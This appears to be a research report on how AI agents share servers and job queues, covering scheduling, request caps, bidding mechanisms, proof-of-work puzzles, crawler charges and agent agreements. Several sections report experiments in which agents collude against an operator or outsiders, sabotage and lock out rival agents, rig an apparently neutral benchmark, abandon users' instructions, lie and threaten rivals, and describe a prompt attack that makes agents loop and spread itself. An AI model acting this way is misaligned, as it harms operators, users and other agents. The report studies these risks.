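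Splitting a server equally between jobs at every moment can make them take longer on average, even if the server is never idle. If two jobs would each take 100 seconds alone and both get half the server, they both finish after 200 seconds. If they run one after the other, they finish after 100 and 200 seconds, so the average falls to 150 and neither finishes later. Yang and colleagues tested this with two agents merging documents on one GPU. The agents took 210 seconds on average with equal shares and 166 in sequence, and running in sequence delayed neither.

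Their scheduler therefore estimates the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing and serves them in that order, giving each as much of the GPU as it can use. It reduced the average completion time by 57.5 percent compared with a scheduler that always serves the user who has received the least so far. About 8 percent of agents finished later than they would have otherwise, by less than 10 percent on average. The method depends on predicting how much work an agent will need. Yang and colleagues did this with a small neural network for each type of agent, trained on 100 past runs. Prediction is easier for agents that repeat similar tasks than for a coding agent that may try three approaches before one works.

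### A few very expensive requests

The methods so far assume that users want their own work done, but an attacker may want to exhaust the server, and doesn't need many requests to do so. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to AI agents, describes queries crafted to trigger a model's slowest computations and tie up the GPU memory that other agents need. If the target is a manager agent that distributes tasks, the agents waiting for its instructions also stop working. The survey calls such attacks extremely cheap, but it relies on other research and gives no figures for how many requests they take.

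By the memory formula, the long answer in the earlier table uses as much memory as 362 short questions. An attacker who requests one such answer every second can therefore stay within a limit of one request a second while using as much memory as 362 ordinary users. A limit on memory use would prevent this. So would a fair share based on actual use, provided that the server can interrupt a running request. Yang and colleagues' scheduler can't, since it lets every running model call finish before it switches to another agent.

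Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack in which a prompt makes an agent reason in endless loops or produce masses of useless text, and pass the same prompt on to the agents it works with. The requests come from legitimate users' agents, so blocking the attacker's account wouldn't stop them. A token budget like HiveMind's would eventually stop each affected agent, whatever the cause.

Budgets and caps work without anyone deciding whether an agent is hostile, faulty or merely ambitious, but they also affect honest users. Cutting the longest permitted answer from 5,000 tokens to 500 would reduce the load from the long request in the table by 93 percent. It would also force an agent writing a long program to work in pieces and reread its earlier work each time, which takes more requests and uses some of the capacity the cap was meant to save.

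## Charging for requests

Charging for each request lets an agent keep sending requests as long as each is worth more to it than the charge, whereas a cap stops the agent at the same point whether its next request is trivial or urgent. If the charge also matches the burden the request places on the operator and other users, agents have no reason to send requests that do more harm than good.

In the contest for a free slot, raising the cost of a request a hundredfold cuts the number of requests a hundredfold. If a slot is worth 1 and a request costs its sender 0.0001, a charge of 0.0099 per request raises that cost to 0.01, and ten agents together send 90 requests per slot instead of 9,000. The server in the earlier illustration then completes 5.3 jobs a second instead of almost none.

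The agents spend 0.9 per slot with or without the charge. Without it, all of that goes on processor time and network traffic. With it, 99 percent goes to the operator, who can return the money to the users or buy more capacity.

Even at that price, polls use almost half of the server's capacity. A poll uses a hundredth as much capacity as a job, so the charge roughly covers the work that the poll displaces. But each poll also lowers every other agent's chance of winning the slot, and the charge doesn't cover that. To get down to one request per slot, the operator would have to raise the charge to 0.9, nearly as much as the slot is worth, so it makes more sense to sell the capacity itself.

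### Bidding for a share of the server

Frank Kelly proposed a simple way to do this for communication networks in 1997. Each agent i names an amount x_i and pays it. If X is the sum of all the bids and C is the capacity, then

agent i's share = C × x_i ÷ X

Everyone pays the same price per unit, X ÷ C. Each agent's share is its fraction of the total bids, just as its chance of a slot in the polling race was its fraction of all the polls. But an agent can raise its bid by changing a number in one message, so the server does no more work for a bid of $5 than for one of 5 cents.

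Suppose agents A and B share 100 units of capacity. The first unit is worth 12 cents to A and 8 cents to B, and each further unit is worth 0.08 cents less to either agent than the one before. At a price of 6 cents a unit, A wants 75 units and B wants 25, so they bid $4.50 and $1.50. The bids total $6 for 100 units, which matches the price of 6 cents a unit. No other division of the 100 units has a higher total value to the two agents.

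A can do better if it realizes that its own bid affects the price. By bidding $3.50 instead of $4.50, it brings the price down to 5 cents and gets 70 units. It saves a dollar and loses capacity worth only 31 cents. B has a similar reason to hold back, though a weaker one because it buys less. Neither can gain by changing its bid once this holds for both:

value of one more unit × (1 − own fraction of the capacity) = price per unit

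| How the agents share | A's units | B's units | Price per unit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no bidding | 50 | 50 | None | $8.00 |
| Bidding, with the price taken as given | 75 | 25 | 6.0 cents | $8.50 |
| Bidding strategically | 60 | 40 | 2.9 cents | $8.32 |

When the two agents bid strategically, they lose about 2 percent of the best possible value but still do better than with an equal split. The operator's income falls by more than half, from $6.00 to $2.88.

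### How much strategic bidding can lose

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove that the loss never exceeds a quarter of the best possible value. They also restate Kelly's result that users who take the price as given divide the capacity in the most valuable way.

The worst case has one agent that values each unit at 1 and a great many small agents that value it less. Set the capacity at 1 and let the big agent end up with a fraction d. By the condition above, the price is 1 − d. Each small agent has almost none of the capacity, so its bids hardly affect the price, and a unit must be worth about 1 − d to it. The total value is then

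d × 1 + (1 − d) × (1 − d)

The total value is smallest when d is one half, where it equals 3/4. Giving everything to the big agent would have been worth 1. Having many agents therefore doesn't guarantee an efficient result, because one dominant bidder among them can still gain by bidding less.

The proof requires at least two bidders, since a lone bidder could get the whole server for any payment above zero. Users must also value capacity in money, and each extra unit must be worth something to them, but no more than the unit before it. A job that needs 4 gigabytes of memory and can do nothing with 3 breaks this last condition. The operator can get around this by drawing one winner for the whole slot, with odds in proportion to the bids, instead of selling shares. An agent's expected value then rises steadily with its odds. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that economists call this a raffle.

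The one-quarter limit on lost value applies when each agent has settled on its best bid given the others' bids. It doesn't automatically extend to agents that are unsure what others' jobs are worth, which *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) treats as a separate question. It also doesn't hold if the operator can add capacity at a cost, as a cloud provider can. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* puts the worst loss in that case at about 34 percent of the value left after paying for the capacity.

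Other rules lose less efficiency. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) describes one by Sanghavi and Hajek that limits the loss to an eighth when there are two users. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each agent for the value that the others lose because of its presence, and in theory it loses no efficiency. But each agent has to report how much it values every possible amount of capacity, whereas Kelly's mechanism needs only a single number from each agent. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) describes VCG as completely impractical for this purpose.

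### What AI agents bid

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Gemini Pro bid against each other in Kelly's mechanism. In their main example, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. At the strategic equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying.

The bids depended heavily on the prompt. Agents instructed to maximize only their current-round payoff settled at the equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. Agents instructed to maximize their total over several rounds changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. When the prompt left unclear whether the game had one round or many, agents behaved unstably.

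A fourth prompt included an explanation that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and the costs would drop. It also included advice to bid well below the equilibrium as a signal, match an opponent that did the same, and punish one that didn't. In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first got only a third of the resource but kept 0.57 after paying its bid, more than before. It held its bid at 0.1, reasoning that both would keep 0.9 if the other matched it. Over three successive trials of ten rounds, the agents' payoffs moved toward what Yao and colleagues call the social optimum and eventually reached it.

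That optimum doesn't count the operator's income. Yao and colleagues add up what the agents keep after paying, so every payment counts as a loss. Johari and Tsitsiklis count only the value of the capacity, because a payment just transfers money. By their measure, the equilibrium in this example was already optimal, since the two agents valued the resource equally and any division of it was worth 2. Lowering both bids from 0.5 to 0.1 creates no value and cuts the operator's income from 1 to 0.2, so the agents were in effect following instructions to collude against the operator.

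Yao and colleagues explain the low bids by a concern for fairness, which they found in the agents' written reasoning. They model an agent as if it maximized

own payoff + θ × (others' estimated payoffs) − (γ ÷ 2) × (sum of squared differences between its bid and theirs)

Here θ is the weight an agent gives to the others' payoffs, and γ is the weight it gives to matching their bids. The published round-by-round values of θ and γ come from a second game, in which agents choose quantities to produce. In that game, θ rose as the agents reciprocated each other's concessions, collapsed when an opponent broke the pattern, and faded as the last round approached. Yao and colleagues derived these rules from the same behavior the rules describe, so the good fit isn't independent evidence for them.

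In larger groups, agents cooperated if they could see every individual bid. When they saw only the total, which is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff, they acted erratically and never reached the low-bid outcome. Yao and colleagues read this as a further sign of fairness, because agents can't match bids they can't see. But the agents may equally have needed the individual bids to identify and punish rivals. Either way, an operator that wants to discourage collusion should probably publish the price but not the individual bids.

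Agents that habitually match bids could also defeat the mechanism's purpose, which is to give more to agents that need more. In the second game, agents with slightly different values still acted alike, and they acted on their own interests only when the gap was large. If A and B in the earlier example matched bids, they would return to the equal split worth $8.00.

The experiment is small, and the prompts supplied the payoff formula, which an agent placing real jobs would not have. But it shows that a current model can find the selfish equilibrium when its goal includes the payment, and Johari and Tsitsiklis's guarantee applies at that equilibrium.

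### Paying with computation

An operator that can't bill its users can require them to do some computation instead. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender compute a moderately hard function of each message before the recipient's software accepts it. They intended the method for any shared resource, where users would compute the function on their identifier and the time of the request. The function must be slow to compute and quick to check, and they suggest 10 seconds for the sender and a hundredth of a second for the check. It must also take bulk senders as long on the thousandth request as on the first.

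Modern versions of the puzzle use hash functions, which turn any text into a number that is practically impossible to predict. The sender has to find extra text that makes the number start with n zeros in binary. According to *What is proof-of-work?* (2018), this takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one hash. With n at 20, that is about a million attempts. Each further zero doubles the work, so a server can easily make the puzzle harder when it is busy. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes servers that reserve no resources for a connection until the client has solved its puzzle.

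If a daemon had to solve a 10-second puzzle before each request, it could send at most 360 requests an hour from one processor core. This limit would hold even if the agent ignored how much computing each request took. But an agent with 16 cores could send 16 times as many, so the puzzle favors whoever has the most hardware.

Puzzles also waste computing power, because agents must perform calculations that nobody needs. Dwork and Naor acknowledged that the computation serves only as a deterrent and hoped someone would find a function that was also useful. Their design does include a shortcut, a secret that makes the function easy to compute, which the operator can use to let selected senders through with little computation.

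Websites now use such puzzles against AI crawlers. Anubis, a popular tool, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before loading a page. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the tool's own documentation describes puzzles as a complement to stronger methods, such as identifying bots by the technical traces they leave. A discussion thread started by moelf, *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*, links to a post from the code-hosting site Codeberg. The thread's title is weak evidence, but its claim is plausible because solving puzzles costs little for anyone with a data center. If an hour on one core costs 4 cents, a one-second puzzle costs about a thousandth of a cent, or $11 for a million pages. To cost a crawler a tenth of a cent per page, the puzzle would have to run for 90 seconds, and human visitors would have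 to wait too.

### Charging crawlers by the page

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, offers a service called Pay Per Crawl with a minimum price of a tenth of a cent per page. Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that each site sets its own price, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the site. At the minimum price, a million pages cost a crawler $1,000, compared with $11 if each page required a one-second puzzle. Amazon Web Services offers a similar charge per request.

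These schemes are meant to pay publishers for content, and they are only partly suited to controlling overload. A crawler that keeps a copy of a page pays once, however often it uses the copy. Publishers see this as a drawback, but it helps the server because the charge discourages repeat visits. Sites can also set different prices for different content, so they could charge more for rarely read pages that a cache doesn't hold. However, a fixed price doesn't rise at the busiest times, when an extra request does the most harm.

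The results so far are modest. Rijo reports that Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in November 2026 and that Cloudflare hadn't named any crawler that pays through it. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare describe a growing market but give no figures for paid crawls, and they argue that buyers and sellers need better ways to find each other before pricing can improve. The chief executive of TollBit, which runs a similar paywall for bots, told Digiday that nearly 20 percent of its almost 7,000 sites had earned money, from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month (*The Washington Post's Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*). TollBit's other co-founder said in April that this revenue wouldn't make a big difference to publishers' annual results, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Publishers urged to embrace future where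 bot readers provide majority of revenue*.

None of these accounts shows whether crawlers fetch fewer pages when they have to pay. A site can also charge only the crawlers it recognizes. TollBit's figures in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* show that 30 percent of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 ignored a site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may visit. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes the crawling that gets past gatekeepers such as Cloudflare as much larger than the crawling by bots that identify themselves. If only the bots that identify themselves pay, a charge gives operators a reason to disguise their crawlers. The operator of a job queue can enforce a charge more easily, because it can refuse any job that arrives without an account to bill.

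### Who can pay, and with whose money

An agent's budget may reflect its user's wealth more than the importance of its job. Suppose one agent's job is worth $100 with the whole server and proportionally less with a smaller share, but its user has only 10 cents to bid. A rival's job is worth $2 on the same terms. In Kelly's mechanism, the rival does best by bidding about 35 cents, which gets it 78 percent of the capacity. The total value is then about $24 out of a possible $100, far below the three-quarters guaranteed when agents can afford their best bids.

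Operators can avoid this by giving every user the same budget of credits that have no cash value. Say two agents each get 10 credits a day and share 100 units of capacity in the morning and another 100 in the afternoon. A unit is worth 3 points to one agent in the morning and 1 point in the afternoon, and the reverse is true for the other agent. An equal split gives each agent 50 units in both periods, worth 200 points in total. If capacity is instead divided in proportion to bids, and each agent bids 8 credits in its busy period and 2 in the other, each gets 80 units in its busy period and 20 in the other, worth 260 points in total.

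If users can sell their credits for cash, wealthier users can again buy more access, and a user with ten accounts gets ten budgets. Johari and Tsitsiklis's guarantee also doesn't apply directly, because it depends on users preferring to keep what they don't spend, and there is no value in keeping a credit that expires. An agent with 5 credits left in the evening has no reason not to spend them on polling or unimportant work.

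The charge may also fail to influence the agent, because the agent is spending its user's money. Yao and colleagues' agents weighed their payments because the prompt included them in the payoff. An agent told only to get a job through by tonight has no such reason to consider payments, and a daemon doesn't check prices unless the agent wrote it to. A hard spending limit still stops the flood, though perhaps before the agent has placed its job. At a tenth of a cent per request, $1 buys 1,000 requests, which a daemon sending 30 a second uses up in 33 seconds.

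Bidders that collude, as the agents did under the fourth prompt, mainly hurt an operator that depends on the income from bids. A minimum price per unit limits how much they can save by colluding. If agents bid with credits instead of money, the operator has no income to lose, but the agents could still agree on bids that don't reflect how much each agent needs.

Charging for requests also uses server capacity. If checking a payment used as much capacity as answering a poll, each of the 90 requests per slot would use 2 units instead of 1, and the server would complete 3.6 jobs a second instead of 5.3. An operator can reduce this load by counting requests and sending a bill later, or by checking payments at a gateway. If the operator keeps a waiting list, it needs to charge only once per job and can use the price to decide which jobs run first.

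## Agreements among the agents

The agents in the job-queue experiment could not talk to one another. Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents could agree on practices and protocols, might prevent such failures. It adds that success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate. Anthropic has not published a run of the job queue with a forum, so there is no figure to compare with the 2.4 million requests.

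Agents did have forums in two other experiments in the same post. In the search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the agents with the forum used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. These agents also had little to compete for. In the game-building test, where agents depended on one another's code, a forum didn't prevent disorder. Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files, but agents can't divide a single queue that way.

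The token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues gives a better idea of how much agents might gain by communicating. Exchanging messages raised Opus 5's result from 7 to 30 percent of the best plan's, less than half of what a single coordinator achieved.

### A rule, a way to see breaches and a consequence

Agents that share a queue could agree to take turns, keep to a request quota, or hand their jobs to one scheduler that makes requests for all of them. But a turn is wasted if the agent has crashed or has no job ready, a quota needs revising whenever agents arrive or leave, and a scheduler needs someone to run it.

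Agents may also break a rule unintentionally. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, let coding agents coordinate through a shared file. An agent had to take a lock before changing the file, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor also gave them a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

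When one agent breaks an agreement about polling a shared queue, the others can easily notice the effect but have trouble tracing the cause. In the earlier illustration, twenty agents share a server, and each gets about 29 jobs a minute if all poll once a second. If one agent starts polling 30 times a second, the others drop to about 12 jobs a minute. They would see the same drop if 29 new agents joined and each kept to one poll a second.

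The others can retaliate by polling 30 times a second too. They lose nothing by it, since they still get about 12 jobs a minute, and the offender falls to 12 as well. Whether this threat deters an agent depends on how long it expects to share the queue. Call the time that the others need to notice and respond one period. Let C be what an agent gets per period under the agreement, D what it gets in the period when it breaks the agreement, and P what it gets per period after the others retaliate. If it expects to stay for N periods, keeping the agreement pays when NC is at least D + (N − 1)P, which gives

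N ≥ (D − P) ÷ (C − P)

If C, D and P are 0.49, 5.82 and 0.20 jobs a second, N must be at least 19.4. If the others need a minute to respond, an agent must expect to stay at the queue for about twenty minutes for restraint to be worthwhile. An agent with one job to place leaves as soon as it gets a slot, so the threat hardly affects it.

### What lasting commons have in common

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed at a high level, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had worked out informal rules on who could fish where and how.

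Ostrom found no specific rules that distinguished the successes everywhere, so she identified general conditions instead. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies of these conditions, and about two-thirds supported them. The right-hand column below is inferred from how queues work, not measured.

| Condition in lasting commons | Short-lived agents at a job queue |
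|---|---|
| A clear line between users and outsiders | Fails if anyone can start more agents or open more accounts |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possible if the operator publishes the queue's capacity |
| Users help to make the rules | Possible in a forum, but later arrivals never agreed to them |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | The server can count every request, but agents see only their own results |
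| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated breaches | Fails if the offender has finished its job or returns under a new name |
| A quick, cheap way to settle disputes | Requires an operator or another arbiter who responds in time |
| Authorities that let users make rules | Depends on the operator |

The conditions on boundaries and penalties require that participants be recognizable when they return. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and "no colleague who remembers them". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standardized agent IDs and registries of models, which would help with attribution. A job queue may only need to record breaches under the user's account, since the user will probably return even if the agent doesn't. The user then has a reason to care about past breaches, but the agent does only if its instructions or training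 make it consider the user's later jobs.

Ostrom's laboratory experiments suggest that the calculation about retaliation may be too pessimistic, at least for people. Groups of eight chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. A group earned the most when it invested 36 tokens in total, but self-interested players would have invested 64. Without communication, people invested even more. When they could meet face to face, their returns rose substantially, although nobody could enforce a promise and players saw only the group's total. If the total showed that someone had broken the agreement, players scolded the culprit without knowing who it was. Groups that could also discuss fines and chose to adopt them reached 90 percent of the best possible return. When the experimenters introduced fines without discussion, players fined one another so often that the cost used up much of the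 benefit.

### Agreements that software enforces

Agents that meet only once can still cooperate if an outside mechanism makes their agreement binding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such mechanisms in four games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma. It tested six model setups, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximize its own points. The table lists each mechanism's average payoff, on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 100 means everyone cooperates, and its nearest equivalent in a job queue.

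| Arrangement | Equivalent at a job queue | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent polls as it likes | 7 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | Agents see the records of agents they haven't met | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | The same agents share the queue all day | 59 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | A shared scheduler | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | Agents pay others to hold back | 80 |

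For the mediator and the contracts, each agent proposed a version and the group voted, as agents might in a forum. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. Reputation had only a weak effect, which is discouraging for queues with high turnover. Agents punished partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no history.

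Cooperation was also easier to sustain in these games than in the polling race. By the formula above, restraint in the prisoner's dilemma benefits players if they expect at least two rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues ended the game at random after five on average. Twenty polling agents would need to expect about nineteen rounds. The software also carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, whereas agents in a forum can only promise to keep their agreements.

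*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) compared promises with enforcement in groups facing a greedy outsider. A single outsider emptied a simulated fishery within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the water, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. Agents sharing a queue could vote to cancel an offender's job and free its slot, but this wouldn't recover the capacity the server had already used to refuse the offender's polls.

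Agents agree to limit their use of a shared resource more readily than to remove a member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents sharing a fishery voted on their own laws. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery couldn't feed all five, the share was 2.5 percent. Agents saw a preview of each law's effects before voting. They passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits, but only 1.6 percent of proposals whose preview named a member to be removed.

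An overloaded queue presents a milder form of the same choice, because some jobs have to wait or fail. In a separate test, a fixed law received 8 percent of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 percent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Agents might therefore be more willing to accept a general rule for dropping jobs, made before the queue is full, than a decision to drop a particular agent's job.

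The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that groups of agents need sanctions that are understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than simply more punishment. A ban triggered by the drop in jobs described above could affect 29 honest newcomers.

### A conflict that often ended in a truce

Agents sometimes reach agreements without a forum or an enforcer, but they may do a lot of damage first. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to convert the same program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

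With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, agents left messages explaining their conflicting instructions, undid what they had done to one another, and asked for a human to step in.

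The 98 percent figure covers only how episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked out the others and later reversed it. In most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, the agents settled within two hours, which is still up to half of the available time. Agents sharing a job queue could lose a lot of work if they took two hours to reach a truce.

An agreement can also favor whoever proposes its terms. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but on which it would probably win. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In a queue, an agent with many short jobs would have a similar reason to propose that the shortest jobs go first.

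A queue should be easier to share than this program, because every job can run eventually, while the program could end up in only one language. But sharing a queue can be harder in other ways. The three agents stayed together for hours, could see what the others had done to the machine, and could leave each other messages. Agents that see only refusals from a server can do none of this.

Larger groups can also invent rules as they work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that shared infrastructure adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

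### Agreements against outsiders

Agents can use agreements to exploit others as well as to restrain themselves. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, in which buyers favor the cheapest seller and competition pushes prices toward cost. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

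The formula for retaliation suggests why colluding on price was easier than sharing a queue. If n sellers charge the same high price, each gets 1/n of the profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest gets nearly all of the profit for one round, then nothing once the others cut their prices to cost. Collusion therefore pays if the sellers expect at least n rounds, or three to eight in Anthropic's game. The listings board also made collusion easier to enforce, because it showed every price cut and who had made it. Publishing each agent's polling rate would similarly help a group enforce restraint, but it could also help a cartel enforce its terms.

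A cartel at a queue might not look like an overload. Suppose eleven agents each poll once a second, so each wins 1 slot in 11. Ten of them then switch to a single shared daemon that polls 30 times a second and divides its slots among them. The remaining agent now wins only 1 slot in 31. With the figures from the earlier illustration, the server still runs 9.7 jobs a second while answering 31 polls a second, so an operator who watched only total throughput would see nothing wrong. The two agents that shut a third out of a GPU had a similar arrangement, and it got more jobs done.

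Victims of such a group need somewhere to complain. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models competed to make the most money from vending machines. Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. Agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action. An excluded agent would be in much the same position if it complained on a forum that had no operator.

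### Instructions and training

Telling agents about other users has had inconsistent effects. In the commuting game, a warning that many drivers would see the same tip made GPT agents crowd onto one road. At the two simulated servers, telling Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents were competing had no effect. Anthropic has not published a version of its conflict experiment in which the agents knew about one another from the start, or a version of the job queue in which agents were told to consider other users.

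Instructions about values seem to affect agents more than information does. In the fishery where agents made their own laws, they voted on a fixed proposal to remove one member, with a different short note in each prompt. Explaining the shortage hardly changed the vote. But agents' support for their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent, depending on a single sentence about how they should regard themselves and the community. The programs that models wrote for large-group dilemmas were similarly sensitive to the attitude in the prompt.

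Better instructions don't necessarily make agents better at coordinating. Cursor found that more prompting didn't fix the problems with locks. In the game-building test, Anthropic tried assigning agents to specialized teams and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference. An agent told to be considerate might therefore accept a quota and still fail to release its slot.

Training can change these tendencies in either direction. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated vending market. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also reports OpenAI's view that training models to work as sub-agents made them more willing to defer to other agents.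 Such deference could help a group keep to a polling limit, but it could also lead an agent to drop its user's job because another agent asked it to.

Whether newer models cooperated more than older ones differed between experiments. In the one-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran without any enforcement, GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models almost always acted selfishly. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, the newer models were the ones that made peace. The agents in the one-round games were told to maximize their own points and had no later rounds to consider, whereas those in the conflict had hours to discover that fighting wasn't working.
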